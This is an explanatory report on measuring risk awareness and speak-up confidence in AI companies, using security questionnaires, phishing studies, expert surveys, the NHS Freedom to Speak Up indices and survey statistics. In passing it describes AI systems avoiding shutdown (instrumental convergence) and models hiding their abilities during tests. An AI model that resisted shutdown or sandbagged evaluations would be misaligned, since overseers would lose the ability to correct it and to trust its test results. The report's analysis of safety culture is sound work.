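These studies concern general knowledge of AI, which people find hard to judge in themselves because few know how much there is to know. Self-ratings may be more accurate on simpler matters, such as whether an employee can name the officer who takes safety reports. Companies also compare teams more often than individuals, and averaging a team's scores will cancel out some individual errors. Both points are plausible, but a company could easily check them by asking a sample of staff to rate themselves and then name the officer.

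Testing takes time and effort. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy (2025)* began with 107 questions, and half the participants needed more than an hour for the session. They agreed not to look anything up, and the researchers tracked when they switched browser tabs. A later version has only 12 questions. An AI company would have to write its own questions, because no general test covers its safety framework. It would also have to replace them regularly, because answers spread. It could probably allow people to look things up, since an engineer who can find the right page of the framework in a minute knows enough to act on it.

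### Security awareness and the phishing email

Information security has studied the gap between knowing a rule and following it for longer than AI safety has. In *Determining employee awareness using the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q)*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2014) set out to measure the weaknesses that computer users create. HAIS-Q has 63 items on seven subjects, including passwords, email and incident reporting. On each subject, it covers knowledge of the rules, attitude towards them and self-reported behaviour. It is based on the theory that better knowledge improves attitudes, which in turn improve behaviour.

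McCormac, Calic and colleagues (2017), in *A Reliable Measure of Information Security Awareness and the Identification of Bias*, gave the questionnaire to 197 working Australians twice, about four weeks apart. The first-round scores, converted to the 1 to 5 scale, were 3.84 for knowledge, 4.12 for attitude and 4.01 for behaviour. People supported the rules a little more than they knew them, although the items may differ in difficulty. Overall scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.88, so the questionnaire ranks people consistently.

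The overall mean also rose from 3.99 to 4.06, although only two people had received security training between the surveys. About 40 said that the first survey had made them more aware of the risks, and some had changed their passwords. A company that surveys its staff every quarter can therefore expect a small rise in scores that is not caused by its training programme.

The researchers also tried to catch people who claim too much, using three items with false content, such as "Safe passwords must include the letter 'v'". An AI company could do the same with a rule that its framework does not contain. Answers to the three items were not consistent enough to form a reliable scale, and McCormac and colleagues recommend using more such items.

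A high score does not by itself show that someone behaves safely. Pattinson, Zwaans and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q)*, had 112 university students complete the questionnaire and take part in a laboratory experiment on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to obtain passwords or access. Students with higher scores did better in the experiment, which is evidence that the score reflects more than good intentions. However, the participants did not face the pressures of real work, such as a night shift, and Canfield et al. (2017), in *Replication*, discuss how hard it is to compare structured tasks with behaviour in real settings.

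*Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020), a study in American hospitals that used a different questionnaire, had a less encouraging result. It matched the survey answers of 397 employees to whether they had clicked on a link in a realistic fake email about six weeks earlier. Employees who approved of the security policies and felt able to follow them were more likely to say that they intended to comply, but clicking was not significantly related to that intention. It was significantly related only to workload, and employees with more work were more likely to click. The analysis included fewer than 13% of the staff invited, and one email per person is a crude measure of behaviour, so the study could have missed a weak relationship between intention and clicking, though probably not a strong one.

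At a large Norwegian hospital, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, combined a questionnaire based on HAIS-Q with a fake phishing email to all staff. Of the 80 people whose answers they analysed, 68 said they had at least basic knowledge of phishing. The email reached 66 of the 80, and 36 clicked, so most of those who clicked must have claimed some knowledge. The researchers had arranged for the email to bypass the spam filter, which would normally have stopped it.

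The results are consistent if knowledge helps people who have time to use it. The students in the laboratory were there to judge emails, while the hospital staff were trying to get through their inboxes. An engineer in the week before a model's launch is more like the hospital staff, so a high awareness score from a quiet month may be a poor guide to what the same engineer will do that week. The company could add a question about workload at almost no cost. Most existing questionnaires would not detect the problem. Of the studies reviewed in *A systematic literature review of cybersecurity scales assessing information security awareness*, 18 covered knowledge and awareness, but only 6 covered activities and compliance.

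### What AI experts know and worry about

Field's survey suggests that expertise in building AI does not guarantee familiarity with ideas about its dangers, so AI companies with expert staff may still score poorly on risk awareness. All 111 experts surveyed had at least some familiarity with machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the share was 58%.

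The experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, an awareness score would be very useful to an AI lab, because raising knowledge would also raise concern.

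The evidence for that is thin, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make it their career. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who were unusually familiar with the concepts and unusually concerned. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and self-ratings can be inaccurate. Field also had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and then rate the statements again, but their opinions barely changed.

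A risk-awareness score also depends on which concepts the test covers. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a test of those would have made them look less aware of risk. A test of safety vocabulary would mainly identify who had read the safety literature, because an engineer can know exactly what to do when a model resists shutdown without having met the term "instrumental convergence".

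A much larger survey shows how little a general question about seriousness would reveal. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a study from University College London (UCL), analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers. One question asked what *one thing* most worried them about AI, and the team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%:

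| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk here means catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. The low figure may understate concern about it, because each researcher was asked for a single worry and someone who named jobs may have ranked extinction second. The answers date from June and July 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the shares inside AI companies may differ. These limitations do not easily explain why the answers varied so much.

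Suppose two of these researchers join an AI lab, one worried about fake news and the other about extinction. Both strongly agree that "AI poses serious risks", so both score 5. If the lab's framework is mostly about loss of control, only one of them has that risk in mind. The lab would learn more from an open question, such as "What is the worst thing this model could do?", than from any rating.

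Ratings of seriousness also depend on forecasts. Many researchers in the UCL survey believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, is inevitable. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Two people with the same knowledge of current models could therefore give very different ratings if they expect different things from the next ones.

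A lab can also raise its score through hiring. On the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the safety researchers in Field's study averaged 4.71 and the industry experts 3.71. A lab full of safety researchers would start about a point ahead, whatever its managers did. A high score on seriousness is therefore weak evidence of a good risk culture, while a high score on a test of duties at least shows that people know what they are supposed to do.

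### The dissenting expert

A hypothetical evaluator at the company has spent years testing models for deception. She can name every risk in the safety framework and all of her duties. She strongly disagrees that the framework concentrates on the right risks, because she thinks it badly underrates the danger that a model will hide its abilities during tests. A colleague who joined last month knows a fair amount, has no strong views and trusts the company.

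| | Knows the risks | Knows own duties | Rates the risk as serious | Agrees with the company | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| New colleague | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

The combined score rates them equally, and on the agreement item alone the evaluator appears to be the company's least aware employee. Her pattern may not be unusual. A hospital manager interviewed in *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* said, "The more we know, the more critically we approach AI." The same study found that many people who claimed high knowledge of AI understood it at the level of popular science. If both observations hold in an AI company, agreement items will give higher scores to people who know less.

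Setting a target makes this worse. Suppose the 240 answers from the invented company were to the agreement item, and 24 people disagreed. If those 24 resigned, the mean would rise from 3.77 to exactly 4.0, even though the remaining staff would know no more about risk than before.

There is still a case for asking about agreement, because staff who think a safety framework misses the point may apply it half-heartedly, and management should want to know how many of them there are. Staff may also disagree with the framework in opposite directions. Another expert might know it just as well and consider its catastrophic scenarios far-fetched, as 43% of Field's experts might. A knowledge test cannot settle which of the two experts is right. The company can reasonably require both to know what to do when a test result crosses a limit, and to do it, whatever they think of the limit.

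The company should therefore report agreement separately and set no target for it. It should also follow the item with an open question about which risk the framework gets wrong. The evaluator's answer could be the most valuable response in the survey, but an average would include only their rating of 1.

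## Speak-up confidence and the speak-up index

The evaluator's low opinion of the safety framework helps her company only if she voices it. Whether she does depends partly on her speak-up confidence. Surveys usually break this down into questions about three things:

- knowing the channel, meaning an official route such as a manager, a named officer or an anonymous hotline
- expecting no retaliation, even in milder forms such as exclusion from meetings
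- expecting action, so that somebody with the power to change things looks into the concern

Speak-up indices often include whether employees know which channel to use to report a concern, because someone who feels safe but doesn't know whom to tell will probably stay silent. But this knowledge fits better in a risk-awareness score, and it is the easiest part of the index to improve, since one email to all staff may be enough. If a company averages it with answers about fear, the index can rise even though employees are just as afraid to speak up.

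### Psychological safety, voice and whistleblowing

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error. People often use the term as if it meant speak-up confidence. The standard measure comes from Amy Edmondson, whose *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) covered 51 teams at an American manufacturing company. She interviewed and observed some of the teams, surveyed their members, and had people outside the teams rate their work.

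Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing mistakes. Teams that did more of it performed better, and it accounted for the link between feeling safe and performance. A team's confidence in its own ability was not related to learning behaviour once she controlled for how safe the team felt. The survey measured beliefs and behaviour at about the same time, so it could also be that teams come to feel safe because they discuss mistakes well.

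*Relationships between changing communication networks and changing perceptions of psychological safety*, a study of scholars working in teams, lists the seven items in Edmondson's scale, including "If I make a mistake in this team, it is held against me", which researchers score in reverse. None of the items is about official channels or what management does with a warning. A team of evaluators could therefore have high psychological safety but low speak-up confidence, if its members discuss one another's mistakes comfortably but agree that the executives will ignore their report.

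The same seven items can also produce very different results, depending on how they are scored. The study of scholars used a scale from 1 to 7 and counted how many items a person rated 6 or 7. Somebody who rated every item 5 would score 0 out of 7, although 5 is on the favourable side of the scale. A company that compares its psychological safety score with a published figure needs to know which method produced that figure.

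Management researchers use another related term, employee voice, for the behaviour of staff who offer ideas, suggestions or worries to people who could act on them. The SUPS-Q, a questionnaire used in hospital research, measures this behaviour separately from expectations about speaking up. As *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* describes it, staff report how often in the past four weeks they had a safety concern, how often they kept quiet about one and how often they spoke up. Other questions cover the climate for speaking up.

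*Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, a 2026 study, used the questionnaire's speaking-up scale without adding in the answers about having concerns or withholding them. This makes sense because a nurse who spoke up ten times in a month may be unusually confident or may work on an unusually dangerous ward.

Whistleblowing here means taking information about wrongdoing outside the organisation, to a regulator, a court or a journalist. A speak-up index measures confidence in the company's own channels, not willingness to whistleblow. Low confidence in those channels may even make whistleblowing more likely.

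### Fear and futility

An employee who knows whom to tell may still say nothing because speaking up seems dangerous or pointless. *Fear and Futility* (2023), from the National Guardian's Office, names both barriers in its title. The Office was set up in 2016 to promote speaking up in England's National Health Service (NHS), after serious failings at a hospital trust in Mid Staffordshire.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, provide some evidence that both barriers are common. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker read interviews and news reports and recorded what had discouraged the person from reporting:

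| What discouraged the whistleblower | Yes | No | Unclear | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |

The ranges are wide because the evidence was often unclear. Each range runs from the percentage with every unclear case counted as a "no" to the percentage with every one counted as a "yes". Among the cases with a clear answer, fear of retaliation was present in 72% and doubt that speaking up would lead to action in 71%, so futility seems to deserve as much space in a survey as fear. The fear was realistic, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

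Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. Beri and Baker see whistleblowing as a long process, often with several failed attempts, which is consistent with people losing faith in internal reporting along the way.

Everyone in this dataset eventually spoke up, and most became well known for it. The cases therefore cannot show how many people stayed silent, or whether more of them did so out of fear or because they thought speaking up would change nothing. Some people reported despite both, so low confidence does not guarantee silence.

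The figures on social standing point to a gap in many surveys. A question about punishment by management won't identify an engineer who worries that her teammates will stop inviting her to lunch if she delays their launch. Exclusion is also retaliation, but respondents may not think of it unless the question mentions it.

The SUPS-Q measures futility on a separate scale, called resignation. *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version* tested the questionnaire on 314 respondents. On a scale from 1 to 7, psychological safety for speaking up averaged 4.97, an encouraging environment 4.72 and resignation 3.95. A statistical model that treated these as three separate attitudes fitted the answers well, but the attitudes are related, and a simpler model might have fitted well too. Answers to the resignation questions were less consistent with one another than answers on the other two scales.

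Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile need different remedies. An anonymous hotline may reduce the fear, but it does nothing for people who think nobody reads the messages. It can even strengthen their sense of futility if the company has no way to reply.

### The Freedom to Speak Up Index

From 2019 to 2021, the National Guardian's Office published its Freedom to Speak Up Index, which gave a single score to each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other health services). According to NHS Providers' *On the Day Briefing*, the index was meant to let trusts see at a glance how they compared, so that low-scoring trusts could pair up with higher-scoring ones and learn from them.

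The index used four questions from the annual NHS Staff Survey. They covered whether staff believed that:

1. they would know how to report unsafe clinical practice
2. they would feel secure raising concerns about it
3. their organisation encourages them to report errors, near misses and incidents
4. their organisation treats staff fairly when they are involved in one

*Openness in the NHS*, a study of staff and patient surveys, gives the survey's exact wording for encouragement and fair treatment. The formula is a plain average of percentages:

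index = (know how to report + feel secure + feel encouraged + expect fair treatment) ÷ 4

Each term is the share of respondents who gave a favourable answer. The national figure rose slowly, according to the National Guardian's Office and its page *What does the Staff Survey tell us about speaking up*:

| Survey year | National index |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 75.5% |
| 2018 | 78% |
| 2019 | 79% |
| 2020 | 79.2% |

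The average hid large differences between the questions. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey 2020* reports that 88.3% of staff felt encouraged to report errors, but only 60.9% thought that their organisation treated those involved fairly. The index was 79.2%, so the other two questions, on knowing how to report and on feeling secure, must have averaged about 84%. An NHS manager who saw only the index would not have known that almost two in five staff did not expect fair treatment after a mistake.

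Fair treatment also produced much of the improvement. It was 52.2% in 2015, according to Patient Safety Learning's *National NHS Staff Survey 2019 results*, so it had risen by 8.7 points by 2020. It contributed a quarter of that to the index, or about 2.2 points, which is more than half of the index's total rise of 3.7. The index rose mainly because its weakest part improved, which can't be seen from the total alone.

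Scores differed far more between trusts than the national figure changed from year to year. In the final edition, the highest trust scored 21 percentage points above the lowest, and the gap had grown. In the first edition, 180 trusts had improved since 2015 and 40 had declined. London Ambulance Service had improved the most, raising its score by 18%, according to its *We’re named the most improved NHS Trust*.

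A local newspaper, the Malvern Observer, reported that people regarded a score of 70% or more as a sign of a healthy culture. That is a generous standard, because a trust would reach 70% if 95% of its staff knew how to report and 90% felt encouraged, even if only 55% felt secure and 40% expected fair treatment.

Trusts with higher scores also tended to get better ratings from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects them. For example, SWFT's *National index recognises local healthcare organisation for its brilliant speak up culture* describes a trust that inspectors rated "Outstanding" in December 2019 and that ranked among the best in the country in the index published the following July. Simon Stevens, then chief executive of the NHS, described the link as causal, saying that a positive speaking-up culture "leads to better CQC ratings".

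The correlation between staff confidence in speaking up and trust ratings does not show that one causes the other. Something else, such as having enough nurses, may give well-run trusts both confident staff and good ratings. The two measures also overlap, because inspectors consider speaking up when they judge a trust's leadership, so the correlation partly compares staff opinion with inspectors' opinion of the same thing. The National Guardian's Office notes that the regulator had downgraded organisations previously rated outstanding over leadership concerns that included a poor speak-up culture.

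### The score that replaced the index

A 2021 redesign of the NHS Staff Survey removed some of the four questions, and the National Guardian's Office's *FTSU Index 2021* page announced the end of the index. The Office also had doubts about the old questions because they concerned clinical work and incidents, which left out many staff and many kinds of concern. HSJ's *Leap in staff scared to report safety concerns* reports that questions about errors later returned to the survey, but the index did not.

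Its replacement, the Freedom to Speak Up sub-score, uses four questions that pair fear with futility. One pair is about unsafe clinical practice and the other is about any concern at all. The table combines the spread between trusts in 2022 with the national results for 2025 in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), the last one before the Office's planned closure in June 2026:

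| Staff agree that | Barrier | Agreed in 2025 | Gap between highest and lowest trust in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| they feel secure raising unsafe clinical practice | Fear | 71.1% | 25.7 points |
| the organisation would address it | Futility | 55.5% | 43.9 points |
| they feel safe to speak up about anything | Fear | 61.5% | 38.0 points |
| the organisation would address it | Futility | 47.6% | 46.7 points |

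For both kinds of concern, fewer people expect action than feel safe speaking up. Trusts also differ most on whether staff expect action, but the old index had no question about that, so it could reach 79% without anyone believing that a report would change anything. In 2020, when the survey first asked whether staff felt safe to speak up about anything, only 66% said yes. The National Guardian's Office found a very strong correlation between the old index and this new question, so the index probably ranked trusts quite well, although its scores made them look better than they were.

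The sub-score also uses a different formula. "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "disagree" as 2.5, the middle answer as 5, "agree" as 7.5 and "strongly agree" as 10. Each person's score is the mean of their answers, if they answered at least three of the four questions. For example, someone scores (7.5 + 7.5 + 2.5 + 2.5) ÷ 4 = 5 if they agree that it is safe to raise both kinds of concern but disagree that the organisation would act on either.

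The national score was 6.5 in 2021. The National Guardian's Office's *Analysis of the 2023 NHS Staff Survey* (2024) gives 6.44 for 2022 and 6.46 for 2023, and the Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) gives 6.45 for 2024. The score fell to 6.37 in 2025, the lowest of the five years. On the 1 to 5 scale used for risk-awareness scores, 6.37 is about 3.55 (6.37 ÷ 2.5 + 1). The change from 79% to 6.5 out of 10 in one year does not show that confidence collapsed, because both the questions and the calculation had changed.

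In 2022 the new score, when rounded, fell from 6.5 to 6.4, a drop of 1.5%. The National Guardian's Office wrongly equated this with lower confidence among more than 9,000 of the roughly 600,000 respondents. The same drop could come from about 6,000 people moving from the best possible answers to the worst, or from about 97,000 people giving a single answer one step lower. An organisation that wants to report how many people lost confidence has to count answers, because the change in the mean doesn't show this.

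The replacement no longer covers whether staff know how to report. This omission may matter little in a health service with more than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whose job is to hear concerns, but it would matter more at an AI company that has just opened its first reporting channel.

### The US federal question

The US government's yearly survey of its employees, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, has a single item that comes close to measuring speak-up confidence. Employees rate how strongly they agree that they could report suspected breaches of the law or of official rules "without fear of reprisal". *Does Your Organization Assess Risk Culture?* (Miller, 2022) explains how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, tracks this item as a measure of risk culture. Nearly 73% of NIH respondents answered positively in 2020, and the figure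 was around 72–73% over the previous couple of years.

The NIH wants the figure to be as close to 100% as possible. Miller reasons that the agency cannot identify risks if people are afraid to disclose violations. If the figure dropped, the risk managers could use anonymous surveys or interviews that do not identify the speaker, and could train supervisors. Planning the response is a useful part of the example because few companies decide in advance what they will do about a bad result.

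The item measures fear well, but only the fear of disclosing a violation. It doesn't cover concerns like those of the testers who thought a version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, since they had no violation to disclose. It also doesn't measure whether people think speaking up is futile, and the EU Code's wording about comfort has much the same gap.

### An index for the invented company

The invented company, where 240 of 400 staff answered the survey, could build a speak-up index by taking questions from both NHS measures. It adapts them to severe risks from its models, reports the percent favourable for each and gives all four the same weight. A year later it runs the survey again:

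| Staff agree that | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| they know how to report a severe risk | 90% | 96% | +6 |
| the company encourages them to report it | 80% | 88% | +8 |
| they would feel secure reporting it | 55% | 49% | −6 |
| the company would act on the report | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| **Speak-up index** | **67.5** | **69.5** | **+2** |

In the first year, the index is (90 + 80 + 55 + 45) ÷ 4 = 67.5. In the second year, it is (96 + 88 + 49 + 45) ÷ 4 = 69.5. The company could truthfully announce that its speak-up index had risen by two points, even though the share of staff who would feel secure reporting a severe risk had fallen from 55% to 49%.

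Suppose a company advertised its new hotline on every screen in the building and then dismissed an engineer who had objected to a test plan. More people would know about the hotline, but fewer would dare to use it. Even if everyone answered truthfully, the rise in awareness could offset the drop in willingness when the answers were averaged. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed describe a similar loss of openness among their former colleagues.

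The index also doesn't show whether the same people gave the favourable answers. In the first year, 132 of the 240 respondents felt secure and 108 expected action. Those numbers add up to 240, so it may be that nobody did both, or all 108 who expected action could also have felt secure. The index is 67.5 in either case. The two beliefs tend to go together, so the second case is probably closer to the truth, but the company can count the actual overlap from the individual answers.

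### Weights and the weakest item

Equal weights look neutral, but they are a choice like any other. In general,

index = w₁ × knows + w₂ × encouraged + w₃ × secure + w₄ × action

where the weights add up to 1. The invented company's answers give a different trend under each of these sets of weights:

| Weights | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter each | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| A third each, without encouragement | 63.3 | 63.3 |
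| 10% each for knowing and encouragement, 40% each for security and action | 57.0 | 56.0 |

Changing the weights can make the index rise, fall or stay the same even when every answer is unchanged. Encouragement could reasonably be left out, since it describes the company's messages more than the employee's expectations. Security and action arguably deserve more weight, because they are harder to improve and a hotline is of little use without them. Ideally, each answer's weight would reflect how strongly it predicts that people report problems. AI companies have published nothing from which to estimate that, so any weights will rest on judgment. The company should at least choose them before it sees the results and keep them the same from year to year.

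There seems to be little reason not to report all four item percentages next to the index, since they fit on one line. A common suggestion is to report only the weakest item, so that a high average cannot hide it. This would have helped readers of the NHS index, who would have seen 60.9% for fair treatment beside the 79.2%. At the invented company, however, the weakest item was the expectation of action, which was 45% in both years, so a manager who saw only that and the index would still miss the fall in felt security.

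An index is still useful for ranking more than 200 trusts, or for a board that has only five minutes a quarter for the subject. It is also less affected by the wording of any one question than a single item is.

A stricter alternative is the share of respondents who answer all four questions favourably. In the first year this can't exceed 45%, the result for the lowest item. An advertising campaign that taught frightened people the hotline number would not raise it. However, this measure counts respondents with one doubt the same as those with four, although Beri and Baker's whistleblowers reported despite their doubts. The figure is best read as the share of staff with no obvious reason to hesitate, since some of the others would speak up anyway.

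### Bugs and launch decisions

An engineer files three bug reports a week and has never had a bad reaction. She could truthfully tell a survey that she is comfortable raising concerns, even though she believes the next model is not ready for release and has told nobody.

The NHS results suggest that such differences are real. In 2022, 71.9% of staff felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 61.5% felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. The National Guardian's Office put the gap at more than 60,000 workers. The gap shows that confidence depends on the subject, but it does not measure the fear of challenging a decision, because "anything" includes bullying and staffing as well as decisions by senior managers.

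The difference could be larger in an AI company, where an engineer can find it much harder to challenge a launch date than to report a bug, even when nobody is hostile. A bug has a ticket, an owner and usually a fix that everyone wants. A challenge to a launch date rests on uncertain evidence, sets colleagues back by months and implies that a senior person is wrong.

The listener matters too. *Measuring psychological safety in healthcare teams* adapts earlier scales by asking separately about the team leader, about peers and about the team as a whole. An AI company could do the same with two invented items:

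- "I would tell my manager about a fault in one of our safety tests."
- "I would tell the person who decides on a launch that we should delay it."

Averaging the item on faults with the item on delay would hide the difference between them. If 92% agreed with the first and 38% with the second, the mean would be 65%, which describes neither situation. The item on delay is worth reporting separately because the warnings that matter most may well concern decisions that senior people have already made.

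Expecting action also means something different here. Somebody who reports a bug can reasonably expect a fix, but somebody who argues against a launch can't expect to win every time, since a company that gave in to every objection would never release anything. An engineer who has lost one fair argument may answer no when asked in a survey whether the company "would address" the concern. A better survey statement would be "If I argued against a launch, the people deciding would consider my reasons and tell me theirs."

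### Contractors outside the survey

Companies often survey their employees but not their contractors. Contractors may label training data, test models for dangerous behaviour or run the computers, so they can come across problems that employees never see. They are also easy to punish for speaking up, because the company can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason. A speak-up index may be higher simply because it leaves them out.

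The NHS has tried to include a comparable group, its bank workers, who take temporary shifts when a hospital needs them. Since 2022, those who work only such shifts have had their own survey, with the same four speaking-up questions. In the first year, their answers were in line with those of other staff, but only 18% of them responded, against 48% in the main survey. A year later, 25,865 bank workers took part and the response rate was again 18%, according to Pressat's *National Guardian fears for safety of patients*.

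The National Guardian's Office later reported more negative results from a review of temporary workers. About 60% felt that they had no voice in the NHS, and many feared that speaking up would affect their future shifts or placements. The review and the earlier survey used different questions and respondents, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, the review's findings are a reason not to assume that temporary staff in general feel as safe as everyone else just because the few who answered the survey did.

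Suppose the invented company also has 100 contractors, and 60 of them answer the first survey. Of these, 18 would feel secure reporting a severe risk. Adding them to the 132 employees gives 150 out of 300, so felt security falls from 55% to 50%. The combined figure is less misleading than one that leaves out contractors, but it still hides the gap between employees (55%) and contractors (30%). Reporting the two groups separately has no downside, provided there are enough contractors for them to stay anonymous.

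The questions also need some rewriting. A contractor may work at the AI company but get paid by an agency, and each may have its own hotline. If the survey asks whether "my organisation" would act on a concern, some contractors will answer about the agency.

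## How precise the scores are

At the invented company, 240 of the 400 staff answered the item on knowing their duties, and their mean score was 3.77. A different 240 people would have produced a slightly different mean. A board that sees 3.77 one year and 3.90 the next needs to know whether chance alone could explain the rise. It also needs some idea of how the other 160 would have answered, which can matter far more than chance.

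### The margin around a score

The margin of error depends on the number of answers and on how widely they vary. The standard deviation, which shows how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 0.96 for this item. The usual formula is

95% margin = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √n

so the margin is 1.96 × 0.96 ÷ √240, or about 0.12. If the company drew many random groups of 240 people from a very large workforce and calculated a range of ±0.12 around each mean, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean.

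The company has only 400 staff, however, and has answers from 240 of them. The finite population correction allows for this by multiplying the margin by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of staff and n is the number who answered. Here that is √(160 ÷ 399), or 0.63, which shrinks the margin to 0.08. The correction matters for staff surveys because they often cover more than half the staff. According to ReStore, an online resource on survey methods, it makes little difference if a survey covers less than 5% of the population but reduces the error by about 30% if the survey covers half.

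The same calculation gives a much wider margin for 12 answers with the same standard deviation. With so few answers, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.20.

| Answers | Staff in the group | Margin | Margin with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.61 | 0 |

Official surveys also report margins of zero, like the one in the last row. *Technical Report Te Tauanaki Public Service Census 2025* (Magill and Kalafatelis, 2025) gives a margin of error for each agency in a survey of New Zealand's public servants. At the Charter School Agency, all 19 staff answered, and the margin is 0%. At the Serious Fraud Office, 62 of 74 answered, and the margin is ±5.1 percentage points. Without the correction, it would be over 12.

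The corrected margin is the right one for estimating what all 400 staff would have answered that month. It is too narrow for judging whether the company's training and management reliably produce informed staff, because another year's recruits might have answered differently under the same management. Even in a team of 12 where everybody answers, the mean falls by 0.17 if one person's answer drops from 5 to 3 after a bad week.

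### The margin around a change

A change between two surveys is less certain than either score, because both contain error:

margin of the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If 240 people answer each time, the uncorrected margin of error for the change is √(0.12² + 0.12²), or 0.17. A rise from 3.77 to 3.90 is only 0.13, which is within that margin. With the correction, the margin is 0.11, so the rise probably happened among these 400 people, though it is weak evidence that the training works. For a team with 12 answers each time, the mean would have to change by about 0.8 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

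The share of staff who would feel secure reporting a severe risk fell from 55% to 49% in the company's second survey. If 240 of the 400 staff answered again, the margin of error for that change is 8.9 points, or 5.7 with the finite population correction, so the evidence for a real fall is borderline. A manager should still look into it, since asking a few people what has changed takes little time. The two-point rise in the speak-up index is too small to announce.

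These margins are calculated as if the two groups of respondents were unrelated. Many people answer both surveys and tend to give similar answers each time, which makes the true margin somewhat smaller. An anonymous survey usually can't link a person's two sets of answers, so the company can't calculate how much smaller the margin is.

In a large organisation, a survey can pick up changes too small to matter. The Scottish Government's *iMatter Health & Social Care Staff Experience Survey 2025* tests whether year-to-year changes are likely to be real, and notes that more responses make smaller changes detectable. And if a company tests 20 teams this way, about one will appear to have changed even if none has.

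### The people who did not answer

All these margins assume that the 240 respondents resemble a random draw from the staff, but they chose to answer. In the first survey, 55% of them, or 132 people, felt secure. If none of the 160 silent people did, the true share is 132 ÷ 400, or 33%. If all of them did, it is 292 ÷ 400, or 73%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general formula for such a range:

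lowest possible share = share among respondents × response rate

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

The range is always as wide as the share of people who did not answer, which here is 40 percentage points. The corrected sampling margin around the 55% is only ±4 percentage points.

Dominitz and Manski write about election polls, and they propose a "total margin of error" that counts silence as well as chance. For a pollster who knows nothing about the silent people, the best single estimate is the middle of the range, which is 53% for the invented company. The total margin is then

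½ × √(response rate² ÷ n + (1 − response rate)²)

For the company this comes to 20.1 points. For a company a hundred times larger, with 24,000 answers from 40,000 staff, it would be 20.0. More answers barely reduce it unless the response rate also rises. In New Zealand's survey the sampling margin for the whole public service was ±0.3 points, but 31.5% of staff did not answer, so the range of possible values for any percentage in the survey is at least 31.5 points wide.

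The 160 silent staff would never all give the same answer, so Dominitz and Manski let the pollster add assumptions. If the company assumes that between 35% and 75% of the silent staff feel secure, the range narrows to 47–63%. Readers can see the assumption and decide whether they believe it.

When many staff don't answer a survey, its score can be too high because frightened staff stayed silent, but it can also be too low because satisfied staff did. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) gives a US example of the second problem. It examines the 2022 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which a third of eligible staff answered. Among respondents, 31% were not satisfied with their organisation. The survey's standard method gives more weight to groups with lower response rates, such as a particular age group or agency, and this raised the figure to 34%. Auerbach estimates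 that the true figure is about 20%.

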